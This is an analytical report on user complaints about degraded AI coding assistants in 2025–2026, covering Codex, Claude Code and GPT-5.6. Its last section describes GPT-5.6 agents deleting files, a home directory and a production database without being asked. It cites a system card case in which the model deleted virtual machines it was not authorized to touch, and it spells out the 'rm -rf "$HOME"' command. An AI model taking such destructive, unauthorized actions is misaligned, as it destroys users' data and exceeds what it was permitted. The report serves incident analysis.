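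The same subscriber complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a 7,000-word document after about 2,000 words. On September 9 Anthropic was still monitoring reports about that model. The postmortem attributes the reported problems entirely to infrastructure bugs, but the only bug it links to Opus 4.1 ended on August 28. The three faults therefore don't explain any trouble users had with the model in September.

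## OpenAI's search for a decline in Codex, October 2025

While Anthropic was repairing Claude's servers, programmers began to complain that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, was getting worse too. The complaints grew around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for programming. They were as varied as the complaints about Claude. In the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading* on OpenAI's user forum, some people said the program hung or got stuck on simple tasks, and one found it almost unusable after its preview period.

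OpenAI saw no sign of a problem in its staff's own use of Codex or in its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. On October 31, a week after announcing the investigation, Tibo and the Codex team reported that they had found several smaller faults and changes in how people used the program, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

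### Narrowing the search

The team began with the feedback command. In a version released the day after the announcement, users could label a session as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. Engineers could also trace each session to its hardware, so with enough reports they might find that one cluster (group of servers) or type of chip was causing trouble.

Complaint counts can help identify a faulty cluster only when compared with traffic counts. A cluster that accounts for 60 of 100 complaints is suspicious if it handles 20% of sessions, but not if it handles 60%. OpenAI kept developing the command after the investigation. A January 2026 change listed in OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the program, attached more tags to each submission so that staff could classify it without reading logs.

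OpenAI also moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers. Staff at software companies often run newer or differently configured versions of a product, so they may never encounter a fault that customers see every day.

The engineers then removed more than 60 feature flags and started removing another 80. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off, often for only some users. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations (2 to the power of 60), far too many to test. Removing a flag leaves one setting for everybody. But it also changes the product during the investigation, so if complaints fall afterwards, it is hard to tell which removal helped.

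Finally, a small squad spent Monday to Friday thinking of possible causes and checking them one at a time, until it had rejected each idea or fixed the problem it found. This method suits a vague complaint because it turns an untestable claim, such as "Codex is worse", into specific ones that can be tested, such as "Codex is worse on older chips".

### What user retention can show

To look for hardware that might be causing problems, the team trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention. OpenAI didn't define this measure, but it presumably tracks whether people who use Codex in one hour are still using it later. The models accounted for the AI model, the program's version, the operating system, the time of day, the cluster, the hardware and the user's subscription plan. If people served by one type of hardware stop using Codex more often than otherwise similar people, engineers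 have a reason to examine that hardware.

Such a correlation doesn't show that the machine made them leave. If the older machines mostly handle overflow during bursts of traffic, users might leave because of the wait, even if the answers are just as good. Including the time of day in the analysis partly accounts for this, but it would miss a burst that lasts ten minutes. Retention is also ambiguous because people stop using a coding assistant both when they give up and when they finish, so a better assistant could conceivably lower it.

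OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Engineers choose which machine runs each test, so differences between users can't affect the result. The tests suggested a problem with the older machines, which OpenAI took out of service. The retention data gave some support to this finding.

Even a direct test can mislead, because switching chips changes some answers without making them worse on average. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave a small Meta model 25,282 test questions on Nvidia's H100 chips and again on older A100s. The score changed on 2.73% of the questions, but gains and losses nearly balanced, leaving overall accuracy 0.14 percentage points higher on the older chips. Repeating the test on the same H100s changed 1.31% of the scores.

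They judged such differences with a version of McNemar's paired test that looks only for declines. In one comparison, a larger model processed earlier text at lower numerical precision. About 850 of its 20,282 scores changed, roughly 450 for the worse and 395 for the better, and the test detected the net drop of only 0.3 points. OpenAI published no such counts for its older machines, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or how sure the team could be of it.

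### Smaller faults that users did notice

Many early reports concerned compaction. When a conversation has nearly filled the model's context window, Codex has the model summarize it, clears the window and continues from the summary. A long session may be compacted several times, with later summaries built from earlier ones. If each summary kept, say, 90% of the important details, 59% would remain after five. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance fell as a session was compacted more times.

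A growing share of sessions used compaction, so more people ran into the problem even though compaction itself had not necessarily become worse. The team changed the program to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning that advised users to start new conversations when possible. OpenAI also found that the number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, which is hard to reconcile with more frequent compaction. Perhaps a small group of very long sessions grew without much effect on the overall distribution.

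The language switching came from a bug in Codex's constrained sampling, which rules out tokens that would break a required format. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes continued in another language. In OpenAI's example, the model explained in English where a program called a certain function, then switched to Korean to advise on replacing the call. The Korean made sense as a continuation of the answer. The foreign characters in Claude's answers two months earlier had a different cause.

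Engineers found this bug first and later connected it with users' reports. OpenAI said the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At a rate of 0.25%, someone who ran ten sessions a day for 30 days would still have a 53% chance of seeing it at least once, if it occurred at random. The team published its findings before the fix shipped, so they don't include a failure rate after the fix.

Two other problems came from the model's behavior. The first involved file edits, which Codex makes by submitting a list of changes. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again. The result could be correct, but an interruption between the two steps would leave the user without the file. (Users reported more serious deletions by GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026.) OpenAI planned to limit risky sequences of edits immediately and to train later models not to delete and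 recreate files.

The other problem was speed. Users said tasks took much longer, while OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the submitted sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so a task could take longer even though the servers answered faster. OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent and treated the retries as a side effect.

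### Suspects that OpenAI cleared

The team also published the ideas it had rejected, which helps other developers and lets users see which of their theories OpenAI had tested.

| Suspect | How the team checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software that passes requests to the model | Reviewed over 100 code changes and compared the raw tokens sent by versions months apart | Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
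| Codex versions from 0.40 onward | Ran evaluations on every version | No decline reported; version 0.45 did equally well with about 10% fewer tokens |
| Two months of prompt changes | Ran evaluations | Did not contribute |
| Web search | Ran evaluations | Did not contribute |
| Errors in setting the working folder | Checked how common they were | No change |
| Long delays for particular users | Analyzed delays across the whole system | Up to 50 milliseconds extra per request, from a problem with sign-in data |

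These results depend on how sensitive the evaluations were. Claude Code's cap on message length had also passed internal tests, even though it was harmful. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its tests or the scores, so "did not contribute" may mean either that there was no effect or that the effect was too small to detect.

### A fault on users' own computers

The investigation missed at least one real fault. Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, such as tests and Python scripts. These programs normally inherit named settings, called environment variables, from the program that starts them. Some of these variables list the folders that contain shared libraries, including fast math routines and the software for using a GPU.

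On September 25, 2025, OpenAI's Michael Bolin, in *feat: add support for CODEX_SECURE_MODE=1*, added an optional protection that made secrets such as access keys harder to read from Codex's memory. Five days later, OpenAI made protection of this kind automatic in released versions. The automatic protection also deleted the library variables, because an attacker can use them to make a program load malicious code. On some computers, programs that Codex started could no longer find their fast libraries and often used slower ones without any error message.

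John Zachary Fitch, a user, traced the problem to this change and described the work in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. His basic test was to print the variables in an ordinary terminal and then run the same command through Codex. If the terminal printed a path and Codex printed nothing, Codex had removed the variable. This happened every time on an affected computer, so one pair of runs could demonstrate the fault, which is not true of most model failures.

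In Fitch's measurements, a calculation that relied on a fast mathematical library took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11-fold difference. Fitch also reported that some GPU work was 100 to 300 times slower, but gave no individual timings for it.

Fitch filed the findings on January 8, 2026 as issue 8945 in Codex's public code repository. Bolin committed the repair at 9:19 that evening in California, which was already January 9 in UTC, the date that Fitch gives. OpenAI's *fix: remove existing process hardening from Codex CLI* confirms the cause and cites both issue 8945 and an issue with a lower number, 8472, so Fitch was probably not the first to report the problem. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanked Fitch and described slowdowns of "10x+". That figure probably comes from Fitch's report, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

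The main facts of Fitch's account therefore agree with OpenAI's records, but some of the broader claims are less well supported. Fitch reports shipping the fix, but Bolin wrote the change that OpenAI merged. Fitch also writes that an OpenAI team investigated for weeks and then dropped the problem. The team's own account covers about one week, after which OpenAI assigned the investigation to a permanent team.

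The search missed this fault partly because the code ran before Codex started logging, and partly because OpenAI had left the code out of the builds its engineers use for debugging. A month before Fitch's report, the same code had caused a crash when an environment variable's name contained a non-English letter, and engineers could reproduce the crash only in released versions, as OpenAI explained in *fix: pre-main hardening logic must tolerate non-UTF-8 env vars*.

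The October evaluations included version 0.43, the first with the fault, but didn't detect it. Presumably the test machines could find their libraries without the deleted variables, or the tests scored only the answers, not how long the user's programs took. The retention models also had no information about environment variables. Some of the sessions with increasingly long time limits may have been cases of this fault, since a calculation that suddenly takes ten times as long will often exceed its limit, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed a link.

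The fault explains only some users' slow runs. It reached users on October 1, about two weeks after complaints began to grow, and affected only computers that relied on the deleted variables. It wouldn't make Codex switch to Korean or lose information when summarizing a conversation. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI has published how many people were affected.

The repair did not fully meet the standard of a confirmed fix. Bolin only deleted 12 lines, so the change included no regression test. Fitch recommended one that checks whether programs inherit their variables. The deletion also removed the protection for secrets in memory. Bolin noted that OpenAI had added this protection as a precaution, not because of a known security problem, and suggested a narrower version that would protect Codex without affecting the programs it starts.

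### Changed products, changed habits and higher standards

Some complaints may not have been caused by a new fault in Codex. OpenAI found that users were connecting more outside tools to it, and based on its evaluations, the company recommended simple setups and short conversations. A programmer who gradually adds tools and lets sessions run longer may get worse results even if Codex itself has not changed.

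Long dialogues can cause this kind of decline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, even when the tasks didn't get harder. Automatic quality measures gave poor warning of the decline, because the model's replies stayed coherent and became more alike as it failed. One measure of consistency rose between turns 6 and 15. A developer who relies on such measures could easily conclude that a user had imagined the problem.

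People's standards can also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can choose the better answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

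If the models had become worse at different rates, the better model in each pair should have won a different share of the votes that picked a winner, but in 2024 that share didn't change. Individual voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained, at 1.30 points a month, among easy questions in English, though harder questions could explain part of the overall trend because the data didn't include the text of the questions.

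Rising standards could therefore plausibly explain some complaints about Codex, though probably not a sudden wave of them. At the Arena's rate, outright rejections would have risen by about 2.6 points between the launch of GPT-5-Codex and OpenAI's findings. The Arena's voters were also judging chatbots, more than a year earlier, and programmers who have to deliver working code may behave differently.

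The Arena study also suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Seventeen of the 18 most-judged models appeared to get significantly worse when viewed individually. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in other models' votes, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by keeping an old version of its product unchanged and showing a few willing users unlabelled answers from both versions. If ratings of both fall, users' standards or tasks have changed. If only the current version's ratings fall, the product has probably got worse.

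Outsiders usually can't do this, because they don't control which version of the model they get. OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* that it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. It didn't say in its October findings whether it had done so since the launch, which is an important omission when users suspect that the model has changed.

Users can sometimes check a log to find out whether a different model is answering. In February 2026, a GPT-5.3-Codex user felt the model become slower and different one afternoon. The user reported in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex's detailed logs showed the older GPT-5.2 was answering. A forum post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI as saying that it rerouted some users because of cybersecurity checks and planned to add notices. If Codex had shown the model's name with every answer, this user would not have needed to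 check the logs.

### When to close a report

Finding no decline is good evidence only against declines that the search could have detected. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version on 500 coding tasks, and their results differ on 20% of the tasks. By the formula for paired tests, the developer can reliably detect a gap of about 5.6 percentage points. Finding no decline would then justify rejecting a claim that the assistant now fails twice as often, but not a claim that it has become slightly worse. Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes their test may still have lost some accuracy.

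Tests can be made more sensitive without much more computing. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these cut the test almost in half, and the remaining questions included 89% of those whose scores changed in a later comparison. A developer could run a shortened test like this every day on each type of server.

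The test conditions matter too, since evaluations run only on computers that didn't need the deleted variables would never have shown Fitch's slowdown. Before closing a complaint, a developer should try to reproduce it with the released program, on a computer set up like the user's, at a similar point in a similarly long session. If the developer can't reproduce the problem, saying so is more accurate than telling the user there is no fault.

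By this standard, OpenAI had reasonable grounds in October 2025 to reject the idea that one large fault was affecting everyone. It had checked the most likely causes, and a severe general decline should have shown up in at least some of its evaluations. It had much weaker grounds for rejecting any individual complaint, and it didn't claim to have explained them all. Complaints continued. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 Codex quality degrading over last month or so*, a user wrote "Maybe it's me" but described waiting five minutes for vague answers to questions that rival products answered well in under 30 seconds. The report would have been testable if it had included a session ID and an older Codex version's answer to one of those questions.

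A sudden decline is much easier to handle. On May 15, 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users and applied a fix about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates. Editor J writes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Codex's lead, Thibault Sottiaux, attributed the decline to two bugs from the previous 48 hours. Engineers therefore had far fewer changes to check than in October.

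Users still need enough detail to tell whether a fix applies to them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, someone replied that OpenAI had recently released a fix. One user asked when, because no new version of the program had come out since the trouble began, and another said that Codex was still getting stuck.

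## Claude Code's three product changes of March and April 2026

In its postmortem of April 23, 2026, Anthropic traced a wave of complaints about Claude Code to three separate changes. The changes also affected the related assistant Claude Cowork and the toolkit that other developers use to build agents on Claude, but not the API. Six months earlier, OpenAI had found no single large fault behind similar complaints about Codex.

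| Change | Introduced | Undone or repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Caching change that kept erasing earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of messages | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, at least for users who had installed the latest release. If the changes caused most of the complaints, new complaints should have dipped that week. Anthropic published no counts, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

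### An unpopular default

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. That setting led to the complaints about freezing, and the long thinking used up a lot of some users' quota. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster at medium effort on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

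Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic restored high as the default, and it later set the default for Opus 4.7 one level above that.

This was an unpopular product choice rather than a defect, because the program worked as Anthropic intended, tests had shown a small loss of quality beforehand, and users could switch back. The caching fault was a defect because the program did not work as designed. The length limit falls between the two, since Anthropic wanted shorter messages but not worse code.

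The distinction affects how a developer can confirm a repair. An engineer can check a defect against the design. To choose a default, the developer has to know what users prefer and for which tasks, and user behavior can be a poor guide to that. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, called medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users. Someone replied that they learned of the change only when output quality collapsed, which cost them perhaps a day of work. So some people who stayed on medium probably never decided to.

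More effort isn't always better either. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) quotes a later Anthropic post saying that too much effort "can degrade answer quality". Saxton ran a mid-tier model 18 times on two small tasks at low, medium and high effort. Every run got full marks, and on the coding task high effort took about 50% longer than low. Both tasks were too easy to show where extra reasoning helps, which is presumably on the long, difficult work that many Claude Code users do.

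Some users suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to save computing power. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* places the changes in the context of an industry-wide shortage. Anthropic gave speed and users' own costs as its reasons. The same change often saves both the company's money and users' quotas, so the change itself doesn't show which motive was behind it.

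### The caching fault, turn by turn

Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation on each turn. To avoid reprocessing it all, Anthropic's servers store the processed text and reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. They delete the stored copy after a period of inactivity, so the next request is a cache miss, meaning the servers have to process everything from scratch.

Resuming a long conversation after a break can use much of a user's quota. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny gave the extreme example of someone who leaves a conversation of 900,000 tokens idle for an hour, and whose next message would then use a significant share of their quota. Anthropic intended the March 26 change to leave out old reasoning so that this one message would use less quota.

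Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and sends five messages, and the model writes one block of reasoning for each, R1 to R5. On the first message, the program drops all of the morning's reasoning except the latest block, as Anthropic intended. The table shows which of the new blocks the model has when it starts work on each message.

| Message after the break | As designed | With the fault |
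|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | None yet |
| Second | R1 | R1 |
| Third | R1, R2 | R2 |
| Fourth | R1, R2, R3 | R3 |
| Fifth | R1, R2, R3, R4 | R4 |

By the fifth message, the model's context still contained an edit it had made in response to the second, but not the reasoning behind it. The model might therefore undo the edit or redo the reasoning, which users would experience as forgetfulness and repetition. Interrupting the model made this worse, because a message sent while it was using a tool started a new turn, and the program then dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

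The same mistake used up quotas. Each request left out a block that the previous request had contained, so it no longer matched the stored copy and caused another cache miss. Anthropic attributes the complaints about usage limits to these misses.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a conversation is 100,000 tokens long, each turn adds 2,000, and a reused token counts a tenth as much toward the quota as a new one. A normal turn then counts as 12,000 new tokens, and a turn with a complete cache miss counts as 102,000, or 8.5 times as many.

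Just after the postmortem, a user on the Max subscription measured the effect of one cache miss and reported it on Hacker News. Resuming a 950,000-token session after about a day used 5% of the user's short-term quota and 1% of the weekly one. At that rate, 20 misses in a row would exhaust the short-term quota. Anthropic had tried to reduce the usage from a single miss, but the mistake could cause another miss on every turn.

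### Why the tests and staff missed it

The change passed several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which run the whole program. Employees used it in their own work without noticing the fault.

Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, were routine for some users. Willison had 11 open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones. A few people's habits don't show how common these sessions are, but an hour's break is ordinary enough to be worth testing.

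The table's two columns are identical for the first two messages, so a tester who returned to an idle session and sent only one or two messages might have seen nothing wrong. A better test would simulate an hour's wait, send three messages, and check that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first. Anthropic did not say whether it had added such a regression test.

Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on servers that only Anthropic's staff used, though the company didn't explain how this interfered. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the customer version.

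Anthropic didn't identify the display change. Cherny had earlier described one that hid the model's reasoning by default and let users turn summaries of it back on. If that was the change, users who turned the summaries on may have been more exposed to the fault than engineers who tested with the default settings.

### Running the reviewer on a past fault

When Anthropic shipped the caching change, it already had a tool that might have caught the mistake. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published 17 days earlier on March 9, introduced a team of AI agents that look for bugs in proposed changes. Anthropic was already using the tool on nearly all of its own code changes. In one early trial, the tool found an old bug in a customer's code that silently wiped a store of encryption keys on every sync.

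During the investigation, engineers back-tested Code Review by running it again on the changes that had introduced the fault. When given the code repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the fault, but Opus 4.6 did not. The fault depended on how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning worked together, so a reviewer who saw only part of the code could easily miss it. Anthropic said it would let Code Review draw on additional repositories.

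The result is encouraging but small. Anthropic didn't say how many times it ran each model. If each had a 50% chance of finding the fault and ran once, there would be a 25% chance that only Opus 4.7 found it. The company also didn't report whether Opus 4.7 could find the fault without the extra repositories, which would help separate the effect of the better model from that of the added context. The engineers already knew which changes to examine and which repositories were relevant. To be useful every day, a reviewer must also avoid flagging harmless changes, which a back-test on one known fault can't measure.

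Code review would have helped little with the other two changes, because the code that lowered the default effort and the sentence that limited message length both worked as intended.

### How ablation found the 3% drop

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Anthropic noted that this makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. Weeks before releasing the model, the company began adjusting Claude Code for it. One addition to the system prompt allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

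The limit may have hurt coding because the model also uses the text between tool calls as working notes, such as plans that guide its next edit. Anthropic didn't test this explanation. The line also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had added it to address a tendency of Opus 4.7.

Engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations than the internal tests that had shown no decline. For a 40-line prompt, this takes 41 runs of the whole test set per model, one with the full prompt and 40 that each leave out a different line. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit in its next release.

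Testing 40 lines on five evaluations takes 200 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will look significant by chance. A drop that appears in two models is more convincing. If the models' errors were independent, chance would produce a drop in both only once in 400 comparisons, but the errors of two similar models on the same test aren't fully independent.

Anthropic also said the limit did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Ablation can detect such a combination because it tests each line with the rest of the prompt in place. It can fail when two lines each do the same damage on their own, because removing only one changes nothing and both look harmless.

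The "3%" could mean a drop of three percentage points or a relative drop of 3%. If the model originally solved 70% of the tasks, the first would leave it at 67% and the second at 67.9%, and the second would take about twice as many runs to detect. The first tests may have covered the wrong tasks or been too small, but Anthropic didn't name them or the evaluation that showed the drop.

After the removal, a Reddit user claimed that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief. InfoQ treats the claim as confirmed, but the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the sentence Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. The user had also written a script to counteract five bad habits at once and said it improved the results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user gave no failure rates, and nobody can tell which of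 the five corrections helped.

### Complaints that the three changes don't explain

Some evidence of a decline predates all three changes. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and reported that Claude Code had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. She also estimated that the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort.

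Cherny answered that the display change kept the reasoning out of the files stored on users' computers, which had probably affected the analysis. That is a reasonable objection to the 67% figure, but it doesn't explain the change in tool calls, which don't depend on what the program displays.

Cherny also pointed to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. Anthropic had made it the default on February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6. When another user supplied the identifiers of some bad sessions, Cherny read five transcripts and found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort wasn't to blame. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version of a payment service's API, and it was right on the turns where it reasoned at length.

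This was good triage, because session identifiers let Cherny rule out one cause within hours and find a plausible new one. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated, but the user did so and reported similar failures. The postmortem about two weeks later didn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. Anthropic may have decided it wasn't a fault, or may not have finished investigating. Anthropic resolved the three problems it had identified, but some of the complaints may therefore have had another cause.

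### The promised controls

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its ablations. This control matches its fault more closely than the other new ones do, because a test of that kind exposed the length limit. The company also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model. These measures would reveal a mistake in the harness only if the test conversations reproduced the conditions that trigger it, such as an hour's break. The production checks that Anthropic promised after its serving faults of 2025 may have failed to help for the same reason, since the API was working normally.

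Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use exactly the same build of Claude Code as customers, which should expose faults that internal test versions hide. It might not have exposed the caching fault, because the display change hid that fault in public builds too. But staff who use only the public build can't try new features before customers do, so a company needs some people on each version.

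Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less intelligent. A soak period runs a change for a set time before wider release, and a gradual rollout gives it to a small share of users first. If Anthropic had given the length limit to only 5% of users for its first four days, the other 95% would have avoided it during that time even if nobody had noticed the damage. Detecting the damage is harder than limiting it, because real coding sessions rarely come with a score. The developer also has to wait long enough for faults to appear and for users to notice them. The caching fault appeared only after an idle hour and several more messages, and users then needed time to decide that something was wrong.

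A later account, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), suggests that Anthropic put some of this into practice. In the process it describes, new features normally go first to employees, behind a switch that engineers can turn off quickly, then to customers who get the latest releases, and later to those on a slower, more stable channel. This rollout is gradual, but giving employees features early conflicts with having them use the same product as customers.

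The team now also tests its automated reviewer on past faults. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), every incident becomes a test case, and the team drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. This turns the April back-test into a regression test for the reviewer. As with any fixed test, the reviewer's score could rise without it getting better at finding new faults.

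paddo's main criticism is that Claude does all of the automated reviewing, so several reviewers may miss the same fault. In paddo's own projects, a model from another company reviewed code 51 times after Claude had reviewed it, and found at least one serious bug in 29 cases. But those bugs came from only about ten changes, 12 of the 29 cases involved a single one, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. Extra reviewing can also go on indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change that went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the team now stops the reviewer after three.

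In the best published figures on results, Wang reports that the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That suggests the average change became safer, even with Claude writing about 90% of the code, but the number of bad changes may not have fallen. For example, a team that went from reverting 5% of 1,000 changes to reverting 3% of 2,000 would revert 60 instead of 50.

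The figure is also weak evidence about the April promises in particular. Both ends of the comparison come after the postmortem, so there is no baseline from before the new controls. The figure covers every kind of change, most of which presumably can't affect how intelligent the model seems, and it counts only problems that someone noticed. The caching fault might not have counted, because Anthropic described fixing that code, not reverting it.

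## GPT-5.6 and the deleted files, July and August 2026

Reverting a bad code change doesn't restore files that a company's product has deleted from a customer's computer. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, founder of the AI company OthersideAI, posted that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), Shumer was using Codex in a highly autonomous mode called Ultra, and a secondary agent assigned to review work ran the deletion during a cleanup. Shumer stopped the deletion partway.

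Three days later a programmer, Bruno Lemos, reported that Sol had deleted a live production database. 鹭羽 (2026) writes in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Lemos had asked for a small set of test data to try out an app locally. The model supplied the data and ran some tests, then started cleaning up without being asked. Lemos had made a backup an hour earlier. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost some files but also had backups. Сизов (2026) reasonably cautions in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* that a few such posts don't prove the model alone was at fault.

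On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, explained in a post what OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the deletions followed the same mistake with a temporary folder.

### How a cleanup reached the home directory

On a Mac or Linux computer, the environment variable HOME contains the location of the user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents and projects and where many programs save their settings. Programmers who want to test a program without touching their real settings sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder. Sottiaux said that GPT-5.6 tried to do this and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

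Here is one way it could happen, with invented folder names:

1. The model sets HOME to `/tmp/test` and runs the user's tests.
2. The tests finish, and the model decides to remove the temporary folder.
3. It runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes the folder that HOME points to and everything in it, without asking for confirmation.
4. The change to HOME applied only to the first command, so HOME now points to `/Users/ana` again, and the computer deletes Ana's files.

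If the change had still applied, the same command would have removed only the temporary folder. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether the command is safe without knowing what HOME is set to when it runs.

The AI Incident Database gives the command in Shumer's case as `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, with the location already filled in. If the agent submitted it in that form, Codex could have caught the mistake by comparing the target with the user's home directory.

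Lemos's loss doesn't fit this explanation, because it involved a database and the published account doesn't mention HOME. Sottiaux said only that the HOME error was the most common pattern, so there may have been others.

### Full access, and why people turn it on

Sottiaux said the deletions usually happened when Codex was in full access mode, without a sandbox and with automatic review off. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and networks a program can use. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands within these limits, and it must ask the user for approval before doing anything else. Full access mode removes both the limits and the need for approval. OpenAI's documentation marks it "not recommended", and the command-line option for it is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`.

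Users who turned on full access had not necessarily accepted the risk. OpenAI had explained in April that some people choose this mode to avoid interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 720 needed to go beyond the sandbox, and each would have interrupted someone in the default mode. Instead of turning on full access, other users approve requests they don't understand or write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that began with "python".

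OpenAI responded to this problem with automatic review, in which a second model decides whether each action may leave the sandbox, so the user is interrupted less often. In the sample, the reviewer model approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Sottiaux didn't blame users either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes the statement that OpenAI doesn't want such behavior "even when a user operates the model in full-access mode". Some users may not have chosen that mode, since Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI later closed a way for Codex to enter full access unintentionally.

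### What OpenAI had written before the release

OpenAI published a preview of the GPT-5.6 system card about two weeks before the general release. The card warned that Sol tended to treat an action as allowed unless someone had explicitly prohibited it, and that it could carelessly destroy things outside its task. In one internal example, a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working folders, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

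OpenAI rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of OpenAI employees' coding work, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the reason, and advised users to supervise the model on long tasks.

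*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) puts the rates at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, and argues that someone who triggers thousands of actions a day will inevitably encounter a destructive one within a week. That conclusion is too strong even if the figures are right, because OpenAI's monitor graded whole turns, each of which can contain many actions, and counted other serious misbehavior as well as deletion.

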